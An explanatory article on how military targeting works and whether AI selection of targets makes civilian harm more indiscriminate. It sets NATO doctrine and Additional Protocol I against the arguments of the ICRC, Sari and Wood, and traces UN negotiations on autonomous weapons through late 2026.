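# Rules of engagement and indiscriminate harm when military AI selects targets

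## How targets are chosen, approved and limited by rules

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where, against whom and with what force troops or weapon systems may attack. They may be stricter than the law of war but never looser. For most of the last century, people did nearly all the work these orders govern. An analyst found the target, an officer approved it, and a pilot or gunner attacked it. Armed forces now pass parts of that work to machines. Some software proposes targets to a person, who then decides. Some weapons, once launched, find and strike a target that nobody chose beforehand, sometimes while out of contact with any headquarters.

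Soldiers, lawyers and scholars disagree about whether using AI to select military targets will make harm to civilians more indiscriminate, and whether central command and enforced rules of engagement can prevent that. Some hold that a person must choose each target. Others think a machine held to strict rules could avoid harming civilians at least as well as soldiers do. Still others think what commanders permit matters most, and expect loose rules to lead to civilian deaths whether a person or a machine picks the target. They all use terms that armed forces and lawyers had already developed for strikes in which people chose the targets.

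The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but many of its rules on attack bind every state as customary law. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about how the duty to verify targets applies to machines.

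### A planned strike

Suppose a NATO force is at war with a state whose army stores shells in a depot at the edge of a town. The force's staff would follow *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, which sets out a six-phase cycle.

The first phase narrows the choice of targets before anyone has looked at the depot. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves the rules of engagement and the broad groups of targets that the force may consider. It also sets how much collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) it will permit in the operation. The alliance's supreme commander in Europe passes these limits down, keeping some of the authority if he wishes, and the commander of the joint task force turns them into guidance for the campaign.

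In the second, intelligence analysts find the depot and record its identity, location, function, significance and description. They work out how its loss would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. Intelligence staff at least one level above the task force then coordinate a check on the quality of the evidence. The task force commander or a delegate then chairs a validation board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether a strike would serve the commander's aims, whether it would be lawful and whether the rules of engagement allow it. If the strike meets all three conditions, the depot goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how or when to attack it. Places protected by law or alliance policy belong on a separate no-strike list.

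Expected civilian deaths enter the calculation in the third phase, which matches the target to a weapon. Certified analysts use the depot's surroundings, the type of weapon, and the method and hour of attack to estimate the collateral damage. Each commander can approve strikes up to a set level of estimated damage and must refer any target above it to someone with more authority. Strike authority is the rank or office whose approval a strike needs (NATO calls it target engagement authority). A civilian casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is not allowed. Decisions on some targets go to a national capital. A pre-2026 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* classes targets as "sensitive" if their expected side effects exceed national-level thresholds. A NATO member can also refuse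 to let its own forces take part in a strike.

The threshold for expected civilian harm determines who may approve a strike. Under NATO's doctrine, a commander who stays within the approved level must still judge proportionality, which means deciding whether the expected harm would be excessive for that target. A strike that will probably kill two civilians to destroy one broken truck could be unlawful even if it falls under the threshold. A strike on a major headquarters could exceed the threshold and still be lawful, but a more senior officer would have to approve it.

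In the fourth phase, the task force commander approves a ranked list of targets, which serves as a formal order to the air, land and naval commands under him. In the fifth, the air command writes the depot into its daily tasking order and a crew flies the mission. Before attacking, the crew must have positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is the valid military objective on the list. They must break off the attack if the object turns out to be something else, or if the civilian harm now looks excessive. The sixth phase is assessment, which includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties.

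### A target that nobody expected

While those aircraft are in the air, a drone crew sees a truck with a rocket launcher pull out of a barn. The truck will be gone in twenty minutes. NATO calls the planned procedure deliberate targeting and the procedure for this case dynamic targeting. The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

After the drone crew finds the truck, staff with more focused sensors identify it, compute its coordinates, make a first estimate of the risks and judge how long the opportunity to attack will last. Surveillance crews keep the truck in view so that the identification stays reliable, and they watch how civilians are moving around it. In the "target" step, an officer checks the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage, makes sure no friendly unit is in the way, and gives or refuses final approval. If the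 officer approves, an aircraft or a gun battery attacks, and the staff assess the result and look for any new opportunities the strike has created.

When a target cannot wait, fewer people must answer the same questions in much less time. The task force therefore draws up a table in advance that shows which kinds of target matter most, who may approve an attack on each and how much collateral damage that person may accept. NATO wants this authority held at the lowest practical level, though the task force commander may keep it for political reasons. The commander may also accept more risk for an especially dangerous target, provided the attack is lawful. Acting quickly leaves less time to learn about the target, and according to American joint doctrine, targets of this sort "might not be characterized to the same level of detail" before the attack.

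Central approval through the targeting cycle has always covered only some of the force an army uses. NATO's procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, so a platoon under fire from a tree line must follow the law and its rules of engagement but does not need a target list or a board's approval to fire back.

### Where the choice can be delegated

It is hard to name the moment when someone "selected" the depot as a target. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that there is no such moment. Sari describes selection as the repeated narrowing of a pool of candidates. Political criteria are applied first, then operational, intelligence and legal ones, several of them more than once, until a few candidates remain and somebody identifies one of them just before the attack. A commander could in principle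 give each step to somebody else or to a machine. Saying only that "the machine selects the target" therefore leaves out which steps the machine performs and what people had ruled out before it started.

The oldest form of delegation is to a lower officer. Many Western forces teach mission command, in which orders state the aim and leave the means to subordinates. The U.S. Air Force reasons that an enemy will probably be able to jam or cut communications, so people at every level should be ready to act on the commander's intent when they cannot reach anyone above them. The rules of engagement still bind an officer who is cut off, but nobody senior can apply them to the case or notice if the officer applies them badly.

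Commanders can also delegate steps to a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to decide on. The American programme Project Maven uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data before it produces an alert, for instance to confirm that a suspect telephone is at a given address. By definition, a person must make at least one decision after the software produces its output and before any strike. Sari notes that in some uses the person remains free to judge, while in others the operator may have little to do but confirm the output. He also finds that no existing system automates the whole of target selection.

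With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes earlier. The US Department of Defense defines such a weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same words, and the June 2026 draft text from the United Nations talks on these weapons adds "identify". These are working definitions. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

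*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that a person activates after choosing the target or a specific group of targets. An autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it. The Israeli Harpy, a standard example of an autonomous weapon, flies to a preset area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation.

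This test is harder to apply when a person chooses a group of targets. The American CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases forty small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each one finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. Dropped from higher up, they can cover fifteen acres. American policy counts the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, even though no person chose which vehicle to hit. The June 2026 draft also excludes systems where people have determined "the specific target or group of targets". If planners define the group loosely enough, the weapon is in effect sent to attack any vehicle in the area, which is similar to how the Harpy works. The risk to civilians probably depends less on the label than on the size of the area and what else is in it.

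A weapon that selects its own targets needs a target profile, the set of sensor or data features that it treats as marking a valid target. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, set out the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. A commander who uses an ordinary shell or bomb applies force to a "where and when", having decided that the target is at that spot at that time. With a target profile, the commander applies force to a "what", and the sensors determine the place and time. A profile only approximates the intended target, so it can also match people and objects that are not valid targets. A common anti-personnel mine has one of the crudest profiles, any weight above about ten kilograms, which fits both a soldier and a three-year-old. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms has fewer unintended matches, but a loaded farm cart will still set it off. A weapon that homes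 on engine heat in general will match both an armoured carrier and a family car.

Designers and commanders can reduce the gap by narrowing the target profile, the search area and the search time. CNAS describes two American weapons that show how much the area matters. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a match. The risk of a mistake was very low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. It also compared what it sensed with an approved library, but it could fly up to seventy miles and search about sixty-two square miles of land. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk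 of hitting the wrong thing was too high and increased with the area and length of the search.

These kinds of delegation can occur together. An officer who has lost contact with headquarters might act under mission command, using a target list that software drew up, and launch a weapon that selects its own target within a set area. A human subordinate can at least consider what the commander was trying to achieve. The weapon operates only on its target profile and limits, so any constraint the commander wanted has to be built into them before launch.

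### Two meanings of "indiscriminate"

Lawyers and scholars of political violence define "indiscriminate" differently. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I gives the legal definition. An attack is indiscriminate if it is of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction because the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a method or means that cannot be directed at one, or uses a method or means whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires.

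Conflict researchers distinguish selective from indiscriminate violence by why the victims were chosen. Violence is selective when perpetrators target people for what those people did, or are believed to have done, as individuals. It is indiscriminate when they target people by group or place, regardless of individual conduct. Stathis Kalyvas built an influential theory of civil war on this distinction.

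Suppose an air force punishes a valley for sheltering rebels by destroying its farmhouses one by one with guided bombs. It knows the farmhouses are ordinary civilian homes, and every bomb lands where the crew intended. A conflict researcher would call the campaign indiscriminate because the families died for where they lived, and better aim would not have made it more selective. A lawyer would call it a grave crime under the separate ban on making civilians the object of attack. It is not an indiscriminate attack in the sense of Article 51(4), because the crews aimed each bomb at a particular house.

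Civilians also die in strikes that are indiscriminate in neither sense. Some die through misidentification, an attack on a civilian or civilian object taken for a military target, as when a crew destroys a water tanker that they took for a fuel truck. Others are bystanders, such as people walking past the right truck when it is hit. Misidentification can be hard to distinguish from an indiscriminate attack when a weapon uses a target profile. If an engine-seeking weapon hits one stray civilian car on a road where the commander had good reason to expect only armoured vehicles, that is misidentification. If he launches the same weapon over a road he knows is full of civilian traffic, the attack is indiscriminate because he cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective there.

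## The case that a person must choose each target

A commander who sends an engine-seeking weapon over a road knows what kind of thing it will attack but not which vehicle it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organization that promotes the law of war, bases its case for new limits on autonomous weapons on this uncertainty. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also press for new rules.

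The ICRC's demand is narrower than requiring a person to choose each target. It would require human choice whenever the target is a person, but would let machines select certain military objects under tight conditions. Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others.

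### What the user does not know

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, starts with how these weapons work. Once a user has activated the weapon, it strikes when a person or object in its surroundings matches the target profile. The user does not choose that target and probably will not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

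The ICRC argues that the law of war addresses its rules to people. Commanders and soldiers must decide whether an attack is lawful and answer for the decision. Machines may do technical work for them but cannot take over the judgement. Since nobody intervenes between the weapon's activation and its strikes, people must judge in advance every strike it might carry out, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

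A target's legal status can change with a person's intent or an object's use. Suppose a civilian is carrying rifles out of an army depot. If he means to sell them for his own profit, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is taking them to the other side, he is directly participating in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to move troops is a military objective only while the army uses it that way.

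The ICRC concludes that nobody can write a profile in advance that covers all the signs that a person is protected. It adds that the danger grows with the number of weapons used. Attackers may not strike soldiers who are unconscious or too badly wounded to defend themselves, but swarms of weapons that could not recognize such soldiers would probably hit many of them. Using those swarms might also break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

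The claim that machines cannot recognize surrender rests partly on the limits of present sensors and software, so better ones could make it outdated, but the claim that the person who launches the weapon has nobody in view to judge would hold however good the software became. The ICRC concedes that these judgements are already hard for people, so its argument does not depend on soldiers making them well. It does depend on the law reserving them for a person, which some lawyers deny. The philosopher Nathan Wood is among those who dispute the ICRC's account of distinction.

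The ICRC also finds it ethically unacceptable for machines to select people. That objection would apply even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, but the ICRC keeps it separate from the legal argument. The ICRC also sets aside accountability and policing, and refers readers to Human Rights Watch's 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* for the human rights questions that policing raises.

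### From unpredictable to indiscriminate

The ICRC ties this lack of knowledge to the legal ban on indiscriminate attacks. It reasons that users who cannot predict what will trigger a weapon cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. It calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing".

Some weapons would fail this test by design. The ICRC includes weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after the attack has begun, and it has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose members may behave together in ways nobody planned. Even with a weapon that passes the test, a commander can attack indiscriminately, for instance by sending it over a road full of civilian traffic. The ICRC also counts an attack as indiscriminate if the commander does not know what else might trigger the weapon.

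The reasoning is sound for a weapon whose user has little idea what it will attack, but weaker for a system that engineers have tested heavily but cannot explain. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, yet it asks only for a reasonable degree of certainty in the prediction. The ICRC also objects that a swarm's behaviour can be known only as a set of probabilities. But a gunner also knows only roughly how shells will scatter, and nobody calls all artillery indiscriminate for that reason.

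A better objection is that tests may not resemble the battlefield. The ICRC points out that an enemy will try to hack or deceive the sensors, and that weapons may interact with one another in unforeseen ways, which makes autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. A machine's recognition scores may therefore drop in battle, whereas a gunner's scatter tables stay roughly accurate despite the enemy's efforts. Evidence about error rates is needed to show how far the scores drop.

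### What the ICRC would ban and what it would restrict

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans outright any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly. Under the second ban, a drone that searches a trench for soldiers and attacks them on its own would be illegal, however accurate it was.

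All other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. The treaty would limit how long each weapon operates, over what area and how many times it may strike. It would allow the weapon's use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in and switch it off in time. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

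The ICRC would let a machine select only targets that are military objectives "by nature". A hostile submarine is a military objective wherever it goes, and its sonar signature is unlike a merchant ship's. A utility truck full of soldiers is a military objective only because of its present use, and a weapon that searches for such trucks may well find one full of fleeing families. The ICRC would therefore not let a machine select the truck, even though a pilot who had identified it could lawfully attack it.

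These limits mostly follow what armed forces already do. They typically use autonomous weapons, many of them fixed in place, against incoming missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and almost always with an operator watching. The ICRC fears that this restraint is eroding, and wants states to act before weapons that target people become common. It draws on the history of landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, but most then decided that restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. By contrast, states banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them. It may already be late for that kind of ban on autonomous weapons. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones that can strike targets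 independently have already been deployed in a few conflict zones, but not widely.

The limits would have a military drawback. Armies fight in towns, where civilians are almost always present, so the ICRC's rules would keep autonomous weapons out of nearly all of that fighting.

### When must someone verify the target?

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan an attack or decide to carry it out to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and that no other rule in the treaty protects them. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker who makes that effort and still gets it wrong has not broken the rule. States differ on how sure the attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain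 ask for reasonable certainty.

The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the system. It compares this with minelaying, where several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. The main legal judgement therefore comes at activation, before the weapon has found a target, when the operator must make sure that whatever triggers it will be a military objective at the time of the strike. During the attack, users must still keep their information up to date where feasible, and must do what they can to cancel the attack if they learn that the target is civilian.

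Sari argues that nobody can complete the duty to verify at that point. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target meets the legal definition, and confirming that the target about to be struck is the one that was assessed. The operator can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not establish whether the object the sensor detects is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the actual persons or objects.

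Courts and military manuals support this reading. In *Strugar*, a trial over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. A bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, an attacker must keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it has been put on an approved list.

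Sari then challenges the view that machines may never make legal assessments. If only a person may verify the target, and no person can do so before the machine has found it, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that result, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. The alternative, which Sari supports, is to let machines perform at least part of the duty. Sari would even let a machine perform all four parts if it could verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. Other things being equal, a person would have to do the work if they could feasibly do it with more confidence.

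Sari seems right that approving a class of target leaves out a step. How much this matters depends on what else is in the area. If hostile launchers are the only things in a stretch of desert that could match the profile, an operator who has checked the desert has in effect checked every possible target. If a few lorries of similar size are also on the road, the operator no longer knows what the weapon will strike. The ICRC's limits on place and target type are meant to keep users in the first situation, so they partly answer the dilemma. They answer it less well if the operator's knowledge of the area is out of date an hour after launch.

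### The two readings applied to two weapons

Sari tests the argument on two configurations modelled on real Israeli weapons. The simpler one is based on the Harpy, which attacks radars. Before launch, the operator decides that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and sets how closely an emission must match the weapon's library. The weapon then detects emissions, measures how well they match and selects a particular radar. It identifies the target by the same feature that defines the class, and it attacks as soon as it has a match, so little can change between the match and the attack. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon breaks off the attack.

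On the ICRC's reading, the operator must be satisfied at launch that anything in the area able to trigger the Harpy will be a hostile military radar throughout the flight. On Sari's reading, the operator decides which class of target is lawful, but the duty to verify is not met until the weapon has identified an actual emitter. For verification alone, the two readings differ little in practice, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar.

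The two readings differ more clearly on proportionality. Suppose a hostile radar is equally likely to be at any of ten sites. Nine are in open country, and the tenth is beside an apartment block, where a strike would probably kill thirty residents. Suppose also that thirty deaths would be excessive for one radar. The expected toll averages three deaths across the ten sites, so a commander who looked only at the average might launch.

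The ICRC would not allow this, because every possible strike has to be proportionate and one of the ten is not. The commander would have to exclude the tenth site from the search area, choose another weapon or call off the attack. Sari thinks the proportionality rule does not apply until there is a specific target, so nobody can finish judging proportionality at launch. The commander is still responsible for that judgement, and Sari sees three ways to meet the responsibility. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who then decides. It can make the judgement itself, though Sari thinks present AI cannot do this well enough. Or its makers can program it to withdraw whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

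The Harpy senses only radar emissions, so it cannot detect an apartment block. It could not break off an attack to spare the residents or show them to an operator. For this weapon, Sari's argument therefore leads to limits similar to the ICRC's, under which a commander may send it only where no likely radar site is near civilians.

Sari's account of timing also has a difficulty. The rule forbids *launching* an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a commander can form an expectation about several possible targets before knowing which one the weapon will strike. Both readings therefore seem to require some judgement at launch, but they differ on whether that judgement can be final.

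The second configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that compares its camera images with target features learned before the mission. In standard use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks the targets it finds, divides its attacks among them and tracks each one until impact.

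Here the machine does much more of the verification. It relies on learned features that stand in for the legally important ones, so its accuracy depends on how closely the two match. The weapon must also track the right vehicle from detection to strike. If it also adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds, it would start to change the operator's legal decision about what counts as a target. The ICRC would probably ban a version that kept learning during the attack. It might allow one that stopped learning before launch, since both target types are military by nature, but only away from civilians and with a limit on the number of strikes.

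The ICRC's advance judgement becomes very demanding in this case. The operator must consider every combination of vehicle and place, and the value of each strike may change as the battle changes. Destroying a gun may bring a large advantage when it is about to shell a column, but very little after a retreat. The operator can weigh several strikes together only if they belong to one connected attack, such as an assault on a single air-defence system.

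On Sari's reading, the machine, or a person in contact with it, has more to do after launch. Attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and nobody can apply that rule until the weapon has found the possible targets. A camera might at least detect people near a gun, allowing the weapon to turn away, whereas the Harpy's radar sensor could not detect them. Sari accepts that such caution would make the weapon much less useful, and that avoiding all damage to civilian buildings would be harder than avoiding people. Sending the pictures to an operator would slow the attack and require a working link, and it would help only if the operator did more than approve the machine's proposed target.

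### How far the position has got in Geneva

The ICRC has called for a treaty since 2021, and in 2023 it joined the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in urging states to conclude one by 2026. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the 2021 review conference sent the question back to an expert group after resistance from Russia, the United States and others. The United States said at the time that it preferred a non-binding text.

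In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but left its legal status open. Just before the group adopted its report, the chair stated the group's understanding of its working description of these weapons, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The description applies to a system based on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair also narrowed the exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". Attackers have chosen such a group if they themselves have identified, for example, a particular formation. If they name only a class of object and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon is still autonomous. This closes much of the loophole in the June draft, which might have let planners treat every vehicle in a valley as a group.

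Agreement on the elements did not extend to a treaty. At the same session, Türkiye said that the elements created no new legal obligations and that references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring constant direct control. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes by majority and has gone further. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records a 2023 vote of 164 to 5 for a resolution that expressed concern and asked for a report. In October 2026 the committee approved a call to negotiate an instrument, which 163 states supported, according to an ICRC figure reported by Anews. Support had barely changed, although the request was much stronger. But these resolutions do not bind states, and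 several military powers did not support even the milder 2023 text. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained.

The convention's next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports the conference president's statement that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". States settled on a weaker verb, which English-language reports give as "develop" or "elaborate".

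The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch said the agreement did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

Consensus will still be required when the two years end, so any of the objectors could block a binding protocol. In 2021, campaigners suggested that willing states might make a treaty among themselves and pressure the rest, as happened with anti-personnel mines. The ICRC credits the mine treaty with a vast fall in casualties. It also says that the mines remain because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

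## The case for machine selection under enforced rules

People who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons also argue that a machine bound by strict rules would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers, pilots and bombs it would replace. They compare the machine with what people actually do in war, which includes shooting out of fear and mistaking civilians for fighters.

### Fear and mistaken identity

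Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Fear makes soldiers shoot too soon, and the death of a friend makes some of them want revenge, but a machine feels neither fear nor anger. It also has no life to protect, so a commander can order it to hold fire in situations where the same order might get a soldier killed.

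Commanders could give a robot a stricter rule of engagement than they could reasonably give human guards, because waiting to be sure would risk the robot rather than the guards' lives. Suppose a car drives fast towards a checkpoint at dusk and does not slow when the guards wave. They have a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a man who has not seen them, and if they wait and he is a bomber, they die. A robot standing a hundred metres up the road could let the car reach it, and if the car blew up, the army would lose a robot. Arkin has designed software meant to make a machine follow rules of engagement like these.

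A robot's lack of fear helps less when it is protecting people. A machine guarding a barracks cannot let an approaching car reach the gate, and a commander with only a few expensive machines may not want to risk one to avoid killing a stranger. Removing fear also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which calm people make too.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organization that advises the US military, has studied how American forces came to kill civilians. He concludes that many of the deaths happened because someone mistook a civilian for a fighter. Lewis argues that better sensing, with the help of AI, could prevent some of these deaths. Software might, for example, warn a crew that people have walked into the target area since the last check.

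Some targeting experts hope for something similar. A June 2026 Bloomberg News article carried by NDTV described how software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This might catch a building listed as a barracks in the target file but shown as a school on the map.

The case for AI map checks supports using AI in targeting, but it does not by itself support letting a machine select the target. A map check gives people another chance to notice a mistake before a strike, but they have no such chance when a weapon selects and strikes on its own. To prefer the weapon, a commander would also need evidence that it misidentifies people less often than a crew with the same sensors.

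### What the law asks of an attacker

The ICRC argues that no target profile can cover all the signs that a person is protected. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood replies that the law does not require this of any weapon. A rifle or a shell cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. That duty falls on the person who uses it, and the legal question is whether a particular use, in its surroundings, is directed at a military target and does no excessive harm. Wood considers an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for armour. Releasing it where such vehicles are at work might well be unlawful, but it could be lawful if destroying the tanks mattered enough and the attacker had no more discriminating weapon. The ICRC would forbid its use anywhere civilian vehicles were present.

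Wood gives a similar answer about surrender. The treaty protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the soldier must make that intention plain through a recognized signal, such as dropping weapons and raising hands, and the attacker only has to notice it. According to Wood, machines can detect these signals reliably and some existing weapons already do. Such signals should be easier for software to recognize than intentions, but the argument holds only if the sensors work as well in smoke and darkness as they do in tests.

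Wounded soldiers are a harder case. The law protects those who "should be recognized" as unable to defend themselves, and Wood stresses that this depends on who is looking. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is helpless, while a jet pilot making a second pass over the same trench cannot, yet the law does not ban jets. Since the trial of German generals in the *Hostages* case after the Second World War, courts have judged commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood would judge the user of an autonomous weapon the same way.

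Awkwardly, this means that the less a weapon can sense, the less its user would be legally required to notice. Wood partly answers this problem by arguing that a weapon's limits also restrict where a commander may send it. A crude system would have few lawful uses, mostly in places without civilians or on missions important enough to justify the risk.

In wars against fighters without uniforms, neither people nor machines can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian before anyone attacks. Legally, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Wood proposes withholding fire until somebody attacks. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and software can look for a person pointing a gun at troops. It would have more trouble recognizing a lookout, or somebody phoning in directions for a mortar crew. A cautious force would program the machine to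 treat such people as civilians unless the evidence was conclusive. Soldiers on patrol may find such restraint too dangerous, so Arkin's argument strengthens Wood's.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. The building is full of officers, but five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, also work there. An office block next door holds a few dozen more people. Wood supposes that the headquarters is valuable enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and pose a small risk to the people next door. The alternative is a small armed drone that searches the building for people in uniform or carrying weapons. It would kill all the soldiers, but would probably also shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol.

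The bomb would kill bystanders, and the drone would misidentify some people as targets. A critic might call the drone legally worse even though it kills fewer people, because it picks out a cleaner and shoots at him. Wood answers that the attacker directs both weapons at the same headquarters with the same aim, knowing either way that some civilians will die. He adds that the drone is not an agent and cannot break the law. Like a guided missile, it carries out a process that a person started, and that person is responsible for the result. Wood concludes that dropping the bomb would be illegal if the drone were available, because attackers must choose the means that harm civilians least.

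That comparison with a bomb is persuasive, but it shows less about machine selection in general because Wood assumes conditions that make the drone work well. The building is closed, the attacker knows roughly who is inside, and the drone's mistakes are predictable. The example also leaves out a drone whose operator watches the video and approves each shot. If that were feasible and saved the cleaners, the rule that excludes the bomb would seem to exclude the fully autonomous drone too. And if Sari is right that an attacker must verify the actual persons to be attacked, somebody or something has to check the people inside, including the cleaners, as well as the building.

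### Jamming and speed

An operator who approves each shot needs a radio link and enough time, and an enemy will try to deny both. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their pilots.

A drone that loses its link to the pilot could turn back, fly on to a target the pilot had already picked, or look for a target itself. The machine selects the target only in the last case. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to put guidance on board, but a weaker reason to delegate selection. The case for delegating selection is stronger when the target moves or hides, or when jamming covers the whole route and the pilot never gets close enough to pick a target.

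The law makes some allowance for this, because attackers must verify targets only as far as is feasible, and a pilot who has lost the picture cannot feasibly check the target. But the rule about doubt still applies, so the drone must either identify its target with enough confidence or hold fire. Jamming can also be part of an attack on the weapon's own target selection. The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of failures that can lead a weapon to hit the wrong target.

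The argument from speed is strongest for defence. Most navies have long used automatic guns against incoming missiles, which can arrive before an officer could approve each shot. As Wood points out, an object that such a system targets can only be hostile. Attacks by large numbers of drones could put troops on land in a similar position. The argument is weakest for fixed targets such as ammunition depots, which staff have time to examine. A rocket launcher that will drive off in twenty minutes falls in between, because a machine might save minutes that matter, but a launcher is easier to mistake for something civilian, such as a lorry, than an incoming missile is.

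The demand for speed also weakens Arkin's argument that a robot is safer than a soldier because it can wait to be sure before firing. A commander who buys autonomous weapons to act before the enemy does is unlikely to program them to wait.

On 1 June 2026 Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that British officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. One official said "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating whether to relax such limits.

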